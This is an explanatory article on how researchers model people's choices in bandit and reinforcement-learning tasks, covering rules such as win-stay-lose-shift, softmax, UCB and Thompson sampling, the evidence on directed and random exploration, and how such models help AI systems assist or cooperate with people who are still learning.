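# Modelling how people choose in bandit and reinforcement-learning tasks, and building AI teammates from those models

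## Why an AI partner needs a model of how people learn to choose

People often have to choose repeatedly among options of unknown quality, learning about them by trying them. Psychologists and computer scientists study this behaviour with bandit tasks, in which a person picks one of several options each round and receives an uncertain reward. They also use wider reinforcement-learning tasks, in which each choice changes the situation the person faces next. Researchers use people's choices to build models that predict the next one. An AI system that advises or works beside a person can use such a model, because the system's best action depends on what the person will do and on what it can infer from their choices.

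*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a personal robot helping someone organise a desk. The person does not yet know which layout suits them, so they experiment. The robot sees every layout they ask for but cannot tell how each one feels to work at. If its designers assumed that people ask for what they like, the robot will mistake early experiments for settled tastes. If they allowed for the person still learning, it has a better chance of working out what the person wants. It can also propose a layout the person would never have tried alone, perhaps one better for their posture.

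### Bandits, policies and regret

In simplified form, the desk problem is a multi-armed bandit, or bandit for short. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the name to slot machines, which are called "bandits" because they steal the player's money. The player faces a row of machines with different payout rates and must find the best one by pulling their arms. In the general problem, each option is an arm. Every round, the learner pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the learner. In the desk problem, the arms are layouts and the reward is how well the day's work went.

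A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to a probability for each possible action. Always pulling the arm with the best average reward so far is a policy, and so is pulling arms at random. Here, a human model is a policy that stands in for a person. It takes the arms the person has pulled and the rewards that followed, and returns a probability for each arm they might pull next.

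The usual measure of how well a policy does is regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) the average reward of the arm pulled in round t, then over T rounds

Regret(T) = Σ [μ* − μ(aₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose three restaurants serve a good meal with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and a newcomer eats at the second, then the third, then the first. The first evening adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to their regret, the second adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the third adds nothing, so their regret after three rounds is 0.8. A good meal at the worst restaurant still adds 0.5, because regret is calculated from the restaurants' averages, not from how each meal turned out. The newcomer cannot calculate their own regret, because that requires the averages they are trying to learn.

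Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, use the same situation to explain the central difficulty. Once the newcomer has a favourite, they can go back to it (exploitation) or try somewhere that might be better (exploration). If they explore too much, they miss good dinners at the favourite, but if they explore too little, they may never find the better place. Computer scientists have proposed many algorithms for balancing the two, but none is right for every environment.

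A learner that only exploits can get stuck on the worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example in which one arm always pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The second arm is better on average. A greedy learner tries each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better arm pays nothing on its single trial, and the learner never tries it again. Each pull of the worse arm loses 1/4 on average compared with the better one, so the learner loses 24.75 over a hundred rounds, and the total keeps growing in proportion to time. Losses also grow in proportion to time if the learner never stops exploring. Someone who picks between these two arms by coin toss loses 1/8 a round on average. Good algorithms explore less as they learn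 more. The best achievable worst-case regret, or cumulative loss, grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of arms times the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy learner's failure to partial feedback: the learner sees only the reward of the arm they pulled. Greedy choice would work well if the learner saw every arm's reward each round. The robot at the desk has even less information than the learner, because it sees which arm the person wants but no rewards.

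### States, and states that stay hidden

In a bandit, only the learner's knowledge carries over from one round to the next. In most activities, the situation carries over too. A cook who has just filled a pot has different options from one whose pot is empty. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states, the actions available, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward that depends on the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a bandit as the special case with a single state. An agent can't just take the action with the best immediate reward, because an action that looks worse now may lead to a state where much better ones are available. It usually aims to maximize the sum of all future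 rewards, often with later rewards counting somewhat less.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the whole state. Its observations give it partial information about the state, so it must base its actions on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. In Murphy's example, a person walking through a maze sees only what is in front of them, and a view of a door could match many places in the maze.

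In a bandit with win-or-lose rewards, two numbers sum up everything a learner has found out about an arm: its wins, w, and its losses, l. If the learner begins by treating every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, their estimate of the arm's payout rate is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). One win and no losses gives 2/3, and a loss after that lowers the estimate to 1/2.

Chan and colleagues treat the problem of assisting such a learner as a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the true reward values and the person's internal state, including their beliefs about the arms, and the assistant observes only the person's choices. Even a small problem has many possible hidden states. If the person has pulled each of four arms ten times, the assistant knows those counts but not how often each arm gave a reward. Each arm could have given a reward anywhere from zero to ten times, so the person could hold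 any of 11⁴ = 14,641 sets of beliefs, each compatible with many settings of the true reward rates. Murphy calls exact solutions to POMDPs in general "wildly intractable", and in practice researchers approximate them.

Much of the theory of AI assistance avoids the second hidden part by assuming that the person already knows what they want. The standard framework is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human observes the parameters that determine it, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the framework from toy problems with about ten possible goals to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰, but the human in it still chooses based on the current state and the true reward parameters. Two papers from July 2026,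 *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also assume that the human knows the objective. A person who is still learning cannot choose this way, because their choices can depend only on the options they have tried and the rewards they got.

The difference affects what the robot can infer from a choice. Suppose there are three desk layouts, A, B and C, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot sees the person ask for A, then B, then A again. The robot could model the person as noisily optimal, which means they know the best layout and ask for another only by random error. If they ask for the best layout 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the three requests have probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405 if A is best, 0.00225 if B is and 0.000125 if C is. Dividing each by their sum gives A a 94% chance of being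 the best layout, B 5% and C 0.3%.

Suppose instead that the person tries two layouts and then returns to the one that felt better, and that a given layout feels the same every time. The first two requests carry no information about quality, because the person had none when they made them. The third request means that A felt better than B, so B can't be the best layout. The chance that A is best rises to two in three, while the chance that C is best stays at one in three. That is more than a hundred times the chance the noisily optimal model gives C after the same three requests. A robot built on the noisily optimal model would set up A and leave it there, while one built on the learning model has good reason to have the person try C for a day.

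Neither model is right for everyone. Someone who has worked at all three layouts for years knows which they prefer, so treating their choices as noisily optimal is close to correct. The case for modelling learning depends on how often people discover their preferences only by living with the options. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan looks back on the desk paper and still thinks this kind of ignorance is obviously real. However, he thinks the bandit may be too simple to be an interesting way to study it, and he wishes the idea had been applied to real human data.

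Evidence also suggests that when people pass over the option that looks best, it is not always by mistake. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* had participants choose which of two options to explore. The difference in uncertainty between the options predicted their choices better than either of two other quantities, one of which was how much exposure participants had already had to each option. A model that treats all such choices as random error misses this pattern.

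### Why a wrong expectation costs more in cooperation

An AI with a poor model of people can still beat them. Programs that learned by playing only against copies of themselves have performed impressively against experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small game trees to explain why this success does not carry over to teamwork. In both, the AI chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right. The AI plans its move assuming that the human will play perfectly.

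The first game is competitive, and the human loses whatever the AI gains. The AI goes right, expecting 3, because a perfect opponent would then go left. The human mistakenly goes right, and the AI gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The AI goes left, expecting its partner to complete the best combination, which pays 8. The human errs here too, and both players get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

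This asymmetry between competition and cooperation is general. Write u(a, h) for the AI's payoff when it plays a and the human replies with h. In the competitive game, the AI assumes the human will choose the reply that is worst for it, so it picks the a that maximizes the smallest value of u(a, h). It then gets at least that value whatever the human does. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes the most helpful reply and picks the a that maximizes the largest value of u(a, h). That value is the most it can get, and choosing a this way does not limit how much less it may get. A model of the human may help the AI win by more in competition, but the AI keeps its guarantee without one, whereas in cooperation it has no such guarantee.

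A human model replaces the assumption of perfect play with a probability q that the partner errs. Going left in the cooperative game is then worth 8(1 − q) + 1q = 8 − 7q. In a version of the game where going right is worth 5 whatever the human does, left is the better move as long as q is below 3/7, or about 43%. Left is worth 6.6 with a partner who errs 20% of the time but only 3.8 with one who errs 60% of the time, so the AI should go right with the second partner. The model need not be very accurate to be useful here, because it only has to predict whether q is above or below 43%.

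Another problem, besides human error, is that agents that train together can settle on conventions that no outsider would guess. Carroll and colleagues cite programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. A person who plays sensibly but doesn't know the convention will not make the moves that such a partner's play depends on.

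Mixed teams of people and self-trained AI have done well at Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the AI's individual skill may account for those results, with coordination adding little. The two trees show that a wrong expectation can be ruinous, but not how often it is. To measure that, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked and paired their agents with models of human players and with people.

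The problem is harder than it looks in the trees when the partner is still learning, because q falls as the person gains experience, and the AI's own moves affect how fast it falls. If the robot never sets up layout C, the person never finds out what it is like and will make later requests without that knowledge.

To build a partner that copes with this, a researcher first writes down a policy that could describe the person, or trains one on data, then fits it to the person's choices and checks that the fit holds when the same person comes back later. The researcher then computes the AI's best response to that policy and tests that response with simulated, then real, people who behave differently from the model. Finally, the researcher extends the method from bandits to games with many states.

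## Rules that describe how a person picks the next option

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many rules for how a person picks the next option, some short enough to write on one line. The rules differ in how much of the past a person has to remember and in what leads the person to try an arm that does not look best. A short example shows these differences. A person faces two arms, A and B, that each pay 1 or 0. They pull B and get 0, then pull A three times and get 1, 1 and 0. Each rule gives a probability that they pull A next.

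### Rules that track only rewards

Under win-stay-lose-shift, a person repeats the last arm if it gave a reward and switches to another if it did not. They need to remember only the last arm and its outcome. The last pull of A gave 0, so the person switches and the probability of choosing A is 0, regardless of the two earlier wins.

The strict rule has no free parameters, and one slip by the person is enough to refute it. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, therefore added an accuracy parameter λ:

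P(stay after a win) = λ and P(shift after a loss) = λ.

With λ = 0.9, the probability of choosing A is 0.1. If there are more than two arms, a person who shifts is equally likely to pick any of the others.

A person following the epsilon-greedy rule keeps track of each arm's average reward. With probability 1 − ε they pull the arm with the highest average, and with probability ε they pull an arm at random. In the example, the averages are 2/3 for A and 0 for B. If ε = 0.1, A gets all of the greedy choices and half of the random ones:

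P(A) = 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95.

In another version, the random pulls go only to arms that do not look best. Zhang and Yu use this version in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*. It gives 0.90 for the same history. With two arms, an ε of 0.1 here produces the same behaviour as an ε of 0.2 in the first version. In both versions, the person explores equally often whether the other arm looks slightly worse or much worse, and as often in the last round as in the first.

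The delta rule replaces the average with an estimate Q that moves part of the way towards each new reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that the person closes after one outcome. To turn estimates into choices, researchers usually use the softmax formula, which for two arms is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))).

In the softmax rule, the inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow the estimated values. A person is more likely to pull the worse-looking arm when the two estimates are close, which is not the case under epsilon-greedy.

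Suppose both estimates start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 3. The loss on B lowers its estimate from 0.5 to 0.25. A's rewards of 1, 1 and 0 move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.4375. The difference between the estimates is 0.1875, so P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.5625)), or about 0.64. A was rewarded on two of its three pulls, yet its estimate is below where it started because half of the weight falls on the most recent reward. If the same three rewards had come in the order 0, 1, 1, A's estimate would be 0.8125 and P(A) would be about 0.84.

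In this basic form, B's estimate stays at 0.25 however long the person leaves it alone. A version with forgetting moves the estimate of every arm the person did not pull back towards its starting value Q₀:

Q ← Q + φ(Q₀ − Q).

With φ = 0.5, B's estimate recovers from 0.25 to 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.469 over the three rounds spent on A. B's estimate is now slightly higher than A's, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.48. Win-stay-lose-shift is an extreme case of this model. If α and φ are both 1, the estimate for the arm just chosen is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, while the estimate for every other arm is 0.5. With a very large β, the person always stays after a win and always shifts after a loss.

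People also tend to repeat their last choice whatever it paid. A parameter κ, added to the last arm's side of the comparison, allows for this:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(Q_A − Q_B) + κ])).

In the basic delta rule without forgetting, κ = 0.5 raises the probability of A from 0.64 to 0.74. A negative κ describes a person who likes to alternate.

### Rules that also track uncertainty

A person using the rules above treats an estimate of 0.6 in the same way whether it comes from five pulls or five hundred. Bayesian rules add a measure of how sure the person is. For arms that pay 1 or 0, a person who began by treating all payout rates as equally likely has a belief about each arm in the form of a Beta distribution. Its mean m is the same estimate from wins and losses as before, (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), and its standard deviation after n pulls is

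σ = √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

A has two wins and one loss, so its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.2. B has one loss and no wins, so its mean is 0.333 and its standard deviation is 0.236. The order of the rewards doesn't affect these values, whereas it does affect the delta rule's estimates.

When rewards are numbers of points, researchers often use a Kalman filter, which tracks a mean Q and a variance σ² for each arm. If τ² is the variance of the arm's payouts around their average, the update after a reward r is

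K = σ²/(σ² + τ²), Q ← Q + K(r − Q), σ² ← σ² − Kσ².

This is a delta rule whose learning rate, K, falls as the person becomes more certain. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* gives a starting variance of 100 and a payout variance of 10 for a two-armed experiment that the psychologist Samuel Gershman ran with 44 people. With these values, K is 100/110 = 0.91 for the first reward from an arm, 0.48 for the second and 0.32 for the third.

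These beliefs don't determine how the person uses uncertainty when choosing. Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a form of directed exploration, the person adds b standard deviations (σ) to each arm's estimate (Q) as a bonus for uncertainty, then pulls the arm with the highest total, Q + bσ. With b = 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.333 + 0.236 = 0.569, so the person pulls A with probability 1. The person would pull B only if b were above about 7.5, because the two standard deviations are so close.

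Other versions of UCB calculate the bonus from the number of pulls. In *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023) used c√(ln t / N) for one of their tasks, where t is the round number and N is the number of pulls of that arm. If we add this bonus to each arm's plain average reward at t = 4, A scores 1.35 and B scores 1.18 when c is 1, but A scores 1.69 and B scores 1.77 when c is 1.5. Two researchers who both report fitting UCB may therefore have made opposite predictions about the same pull.

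Thompson sampling produces random exploration. The person draws one possible payout rate from their belief about each arm and pulls the arm with the higher draw. The probability of A is therefore the probability that a draw from A's belief exceeds a draw from B's. A's belief has density 12x²(1 − x), and the chance that B's draw is below x is 1 − (1 − x)², so

P(A) = ∫₀¹ 12x²(1 − x)[1 − (1 − x)²] dx = 1 − 12 ∫₀¹ x²(1 − x)³ dx = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

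There is nothing to fit here except the starting belief. The noise in choice shrinks by itself as the beliefs narrow.

Gershman combined UCB and Thompson sampling in a hybrid, which rests on three quantities:

- V = Q_A − Q_B, the difference in estimated value
- RU = σ_A − σ_B, the relative uncertainty
- TU = √(σ_A² + σ_B²), the total uncertainty.

If both beliefs are normal distributions, the difference between two Thompson draws is also normal, with mean V and standard deviation TU. The probability that A's draw is higher is then Φ(V/TU), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. UCB with some normally distributed noise in the values gives Φ(w₁V + w₂RU). The hybrid contains both:

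P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU).

The weight w₂ measures directed exploration, and w₃ measures random exploration that depends on uncertainty. If both are zero, choice depends on value alone, much as in softmax. In the example, V is 0.267, RU is −0.036 and V/TU is 0.863. Thompson sampling alone (w₃ = 1, the others zero) gives a choice probability of 0.81, close to the exact 0.80 even though the beliefs are not normal. Setting all three weights to 1 gives 0.86. These weights are only for illustration, since fitted weights depend on the units of reward.

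### The optimal benchmark and distorted rewards

In a bandit with a known number of rounds, the best policy comes from working backwards. In the last round the person should pull the arm with the highest expected reward. In the round before, they should pull the arm that gives the highest expected total over two rounds, assuming they choose well in the last one. If U_k is the best expected total with k rounds left and p is the current chance that an arm pays, then

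U_k = max over arms of [p(1 + U_{k−1} after a win) + (1 − p)(U_{k−1} after a loss)], with U₀ = 0.

With two rounds left after the example history, pulling A is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and pulling B is worth 0.333 + 0.6 = 0.933. Steyvers and colleagues had to work through only 35,876 distinct states for a game with four arms and 15 rounds, but the calculation grows quickly with more arms and rounds.

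The Gittins index solves the problem for play that goes on forever, with each round's reward counting δ times as much as the one before. It gives every arm a score that depends on that arm alone, and the optimal policy is to pull the arm with the highest score. The index is

G = max over stopping rules of E[Σ δᵗrₜ] / E[Σ δᵗ],

where both sums run from the first pull until the person stops. It is the highest average reward per discounted round that the person can expect from the arm if they may quit it whenever they like. The freedom to quit makes an unfamiliar arm worth more than its expected payout. Take an untried arm with an expected payout of 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Quitting after a first loss and staying forever after a first win gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 6)/(1 + 0.5 × 9) = 0.64, so the index is at least that. In the example, A has as many losses as B and two more wins, so its index is higher for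 any δ. An optimal person pulls A with probability 1.

Zhang and Yu studied an approximation called the knowledge gradient, which takes less computation. The person values each arm as if they could learn from only one more pull and would exploit from then on. An arm's score is its estimate plus (T − t − 1)v, where T is the number of rounds, t is the current round, and v is the expected rise in the best estimate after one more pull of that arm. In the example, v is zero for both arms because no single outcome could put B ahead of A, so the person pulls A. Suppose there is also an untried arm C, with an estimate of 0.5. A win would raise C's estimate to 0.667, which is 0.067 above A's 0.6, so v is 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.033. Pulling C instead of A gives up 0.1 in expected reward now, but the expected gain from learning is larger if T − t − 1 is more than 3. A person following this rule explores early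 in a game and exploits towards its end.

The rules so far take rewards and probabilities at face value. Researchers can relax that with prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices between gambles. It replaces a gain of x with x^ρ and a loss of x with −ηx^ρ. With ρ below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before, and with η above 1, losses matter more than equal gains. The curve makes no difference in the example, because 0^ρ is 0 and 1^ρ is 1. Prospect theory also replaces a probability p with a weight, such as

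w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g).

With g = 0.61, A's estimated payout rate of 0.6 becomes 0.47, while B's 0.333 becomes 0.336. Under softmax with β = 3, the probability of choosing A falls from 0.69 to 0.60. A designer who ignored this distortion would attribute the weaker preference for A to noise. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* compared gains with losses and found that people used the same two kinds of exploration, directed and random, in both.

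| Rule | What the person has to remember | Free parameters | P(A) in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Last arm and its outcome | None, or λ | 0, or 0.1 with λ = 0.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Average reward and number of pulls for each arm | ε | 0.95 |
| Delta rule with softmax | One estimate per arm | α, β | 0.64 |
| The same with forgetting | One estimate per arm | α, β, φ | 0.48 |
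| The same with repetition, no forgetting | One estimate per arm, and the last arm | α, β, κ | 0.74 |
| UCB | Wins and losses for each arm | b | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | Wins and losses for each arm | None | 0.80 |
| Hybrid | Wins and losses for each arm | w₁, w₂, w₃ | 0.86 |
| Optimal policy | Wins and losses for each arm, and rounds left if the game has an end | None | 1 |

One pull of A would rule out the strict form of win-stay-lose-shift but would do little to distinguish between most of the other rules. So researchers compare the rules over hundreds of choices, using the probability each rule assigns to the person's whole sequence.

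### How well simple rules fit people

Much of the evidence on simple rules comes from one large data set, in which Steyvers and colleagues had 451 people play 20 games, each with four arms and 15 rounds. They compared win-stay-lose-shift with random guessing, the optimal policy, and a "success ratio" rule, under which the person usually picks the arm with the highest (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), where w and l are the arm's past successes and failures. Win-stay-lose-shift best fitted about half of the participants. Most of the rest were split fairly evenly between the success ratio rule and the optimal policy, and very few were best described by random guessing. The screen showed every arm's past successes and failures throughout, so poor memory cannot easily explain why so many people behaved as if only the last outcome mattered.

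When Steyvers and colleagues simulated players who followed each of the four rules perfectly, the method identified the right rule at least 98% of the time. But it can't identify a rule that isn't among the four, and the four included neither a delta rule nor an uncertainty bonus. The study's explanation of exploration was also unusual because it relied on how good people expect the arms to be. Under the optimal policy, the better a person expects most arms to be, the more reason they have to leave a mediocre one. The participants whom this policy fitted best seemed to differ widely in this expectation.

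Zhang and Yu reanalysed the same games and reached a different conclusion. Their best model combined the knowledge gradient with a forgetful form of Bayesian tracking, in which the person believes that any arm may switch to a new payout rate at any time. Before each round, the person's belief is γ times their old belief plus (1 − γ) times their starting belief. In the four-round example, with γ = 0.8 and a uniform starting belief, this lowers A's estimate from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises B's from 0.33 to 0.43. A single win on B would now put it ahead, so trying it again has some value. The fitted γ was 0.81, which means people acted as if payout rates changed about every five rounds, although they had been told that the rates were fixed.

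The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. Steyvers and colleagues asked which rule suited each person. Zhang and Yu mostly gave everyone the same parameters and asked which rule gave the observed choices the highest average probability. They also used the strict form of win-stay-lose-shift, which gives probability 0 to any departure from it. Because win-stay-lose-shift is an extreme form of forgetting, a person who forgets quickly could be classified as using it in the first analysis and as a forgetful learner in the second. When parameters were fitted to each person, the knowledge gradient did only slightly better than epsilon-greedy with forgetful tracking, which predicted choices better early in a game but worse later.

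People may also change rules with the task. Ferguson and colleagues gave 30 people two bandit tasks. In the first, four arms paid between 1 and 100 points, and their average payouts drifted over 400 rounds. In the second, one arm won 60% of the time and the other 10%, and participants had to learn which was which in each of five 20-round blocks. Win-stay-lose-shift fitted most participants best in the drifting task, while softmax did in the stationary one. This makes some sense, because old rewards predict new ones poorly when payouts keep changing. However, when the researchers fitted each model to both tasks together, softmax was best for most people.

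One reason to be cautious about the switch is that everyone did the drifting task first. Another is that the models changed between tasks, because simulations showed that some parameters could not be estimated from the shorter, stationary task. In the drifting task, win-stay-lose-shift had separate probabilities for staying after a win and shifting after a loss. In the stationary task it had one parameter, p, and the paper gives the probability of staying after a win as p and of shifting after a loss as 1 − p. Taken literally, this means a person stays with probability p after either outcome, so the model does not describe someone who usually stays after wins and shifts after losses. Its poor fit would then be weak evidence about whether people did so.

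The form of the randomness also matters. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, analysed 56 people choosing between two arms whose payouts jumped without warning. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to choices not used to fit it. Softmax scored 0.708 and epsilon-greedy 0.650, so people's errors depended on how close the arms' estimated values were. Changing the learning rule made a smaller difference. The plain delta rule scored 0.694, the delta rule with forgetting 0.702, and a Bayesian learner that allowed for sudden changes 0.708. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in the review *Exploration*, also describe an experiment that measured how choice varied with estimated value without assuming a formula, and found a mixture of softmax and epsilon-greedy.

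### Evidence for directed and random exploration

In an ordinary bandit, it is hard to tell whether uncertainty attracts people. They pull good arms more often, so the arms they know least about also tend to look worst. Gershman's design avoids this problem by labelling each arm "safe" (it always gives the same reward) or "risky" (its rewards vary). The labels don't indicate which arm is better.

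The two kinds of exploration have different effects on the curve that plots how often people choose an arm against how much better it is than the other. If one arm is risky and the other safe, directed exploration shifts the whole curve, so people favour the risky arm when the two are equally good. If both arms are risky, Thompson sampling makes the curve flatter than when both are safe, because people respond less to a given difference in value.

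Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, found both effects in 116 people who each played 30 ten-round games of this task. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each added parameter. Value alone scored 13,493. Adding relative uncertainty lowered the score to 12,874, and adding V/TU as well lowered it to 12,689. This hybrid of all three terms scored best, but most of the improvement over value alone came from relative uncertainty. V/TU on its own scored 17,262, far worse than value alone, so these people were not pure Thompson samplers.

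In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested 31 people in a brain scanner and again found a clear shift towards the risky arm. The flattening of the curve was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), but all three hybrid weights were above zero in a model of the individual choices. The weights on value (0.166) and relative uncertainty (0.175) were similar, so an extra point of standard deviation attracted people about as much as an extra point of expected reward. People with larger weights on either kind of exploration also did better at the task.

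The pattern also appears beyond labelled arms. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps studied 985 people in two experiments where the uncertainty came from changing payouts. They found directed exploration, random exploration that depended on total uncertainty, and a third kind that depended only on the difference in value. People more prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety showed less directed exploration.

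Different models do best on other tasks. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* used a task for which earlier work had compared UCB, Thompson sampling and the hybrid, each with and without simpler forms of exploration. The best model in that comparison was Thompson sampling with some epsilon-greedy choice and a bonus for options the person had never seen before. A novelty bonus and an uncertainty bonus both steer people towards untried options, and their predictions differ only once a person has tried every option at least once.

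Some people avoid uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, proposed that the hope of finding better rewards in the unknown competes with the fear that it may be dangerous. In the experiment by Paunov and colleagues, some participants sought uncertainty and others avoided it, which can average out to no effect across a group. The same person may also do both. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants tended to explore the more uncertain option when they already knew a fair amount about the pair, but tended to avoid it when overall uncertainty rose above a certain level. The hybrid cannot reproduce that reversal, because w₂ has the same sign in every round.

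People may also choose the worse-looking arm without meaning to explore. Fox and colleagues cite a study that traced most such choices to imprecision in how people computed the arms' values. They also note that people might learn what to do without estimating values, in which case it is unclear what would count as exploring. In Gershman's task, people might respond less to value when both arms are risky only because they have learned less about them. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras acknowledge this, so they rely more on the V/TU term than on the flatter curve.

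Paunov and colleagues found that expected reward and a tendency to repeat predicted people's next choices almost as well as a fuller model. A model with only those two terms gave people's choices an average probability of 0.708. Adding relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and two terms for win-stay-lose-shift raised that to 0.718. Removing expected reward from the full model lowered the average probability by 7.28 percentage points and removing repetition lowered it by 5.72, compared with 0.11 for relative uncertainty and 0.07 for total uncertainty. Leaving out repetition and win-stay-lose-shift also exaggerated the effect of relative uncertainty.

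An AI partner that only had to predict the next pull could therefore do nearly as well without the uncertainty terms. Those terms matter more when the partner has to work out what the person likes. A person might ask for desk layout C out of habit, because they rate it highly, or because they know little about it. The request is the same in all three cases, but only the high rating is evidence that C is good.

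## Fitting a choice model to one person's data

Fitting a choice model to a person means finding the parameter values that make the person's actual choices most probable. The researcher first has to choose a task that lets the person show the tendencies of interest, because fitting cannot recover them otherwise.

### Three bandit tasks and what they measure

In bandit tasks, the option that looks worse is usually also the less familiar one. The psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon task, which breaks this link by dictating the first choices. Each game has two slot machines with fixed average payouts. For the first four rounds, the computer tells the player which machine to pull, so the player sees either two payouts from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The player then chooses freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one,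 and knows in advance which kind of game it is.

In a short game the player can't use anything they learn from their one free choice. That choice shows how they feel about unfamiliar options in general and how erratic they are, so *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* uses it as a baseline for the long games. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* measures directed exploration as the rise, from short games to long ones, in how often people choose the machine they have seen only once. It measures random exploration as the rise in how often they choose the machine with the lower average after seeing each machine twice. Someone who picks the machine they have seen once in 45% of short games and 60% of long ones would score 15 percentage points for directed exploration.

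These scores need many games, because value and familiarity are unlinked only at the first free choice in each game. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, participants took 30 to 45 minutes to play 144 games, 16 of them for practice, which gives 128 such choices per person. Those choices also don't yield a learning rate. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the same people all three tasks described here, and for the Horizon task they averaged each machine's forced payouts to get its value. They also found that exploring was of little use in their version, because pulling the less familiar machine at the start of a long game never changed which machine had the better average. With the payouts from an earlier study, that changed in only 12.5% of rounds.

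In the two-armed bandit that Witte and colleagues used, people play 30 rounds of ten free choices. Each arm's average payout either stays fixed or drifts during a round, and the different combinations make relative and total uncertainty vary separately. Every choice provides data for the fit, so a researcher can estimate all three weights in Gershman's hybrid rule, which apply to value (V), relative uncertainty (RU) and value divided by total uncertainty (V/TU). However, V and V/TU tend to rise and fall together. When Witte and colleagues fitted the rule to simulated choices, the weights on those two terms had a correlation of −0.79, which suggests that raising one weight and lowering the other would not make the rule's predictions much worse. They then dropped V/TU, which made the weight on value easier to interpret but left no measure of random exploration that depends on uncertainty.

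The restless bandit has four arms, and all of their average payouts drift in every round, so people have reason to keep checking arms they have left. In the usual design, an arm's average μ changes by

μ ← 0.9836μ + (1 − 0.9836) × 50 + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Each payout then varies around the current average with a standard deviation of 4. Witte and colleagues had people make 200 choices in a single run. A long run like this is well suited to estimating how fast someone learns and how strongly they tend to repeat themselves. It is less good at separating habit from a dislike of uncertainty, because the arms a person neglects are also the ones they know least about. Witte and colleagues found that people avoided uncertain arms in this task, though their choice rule had no term for repetition, which may account for part of the effect. Danwitz, Mathar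 and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, studied a rule that does include one. Both studies also set the drift and payout noise in the Kalman filter to their true values, which amounts to assuming that people know how quickly the arms change.

In any task, the raw choices are worth checking before fitting a model. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn that modelling rarely reveals an effect that simple statistics do not show. If a person is no more likely to repeat an arm after a win than after a loss, their fitted learning rate may mean very little.

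### From predictions to a likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability that a rule with those values assigns to everything the person chose. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, each calculated from what the person had seen by then:

L(θ) = Π p(cₜ | earlier choices and rewards, θ), multiplied over t = 1, …, T.

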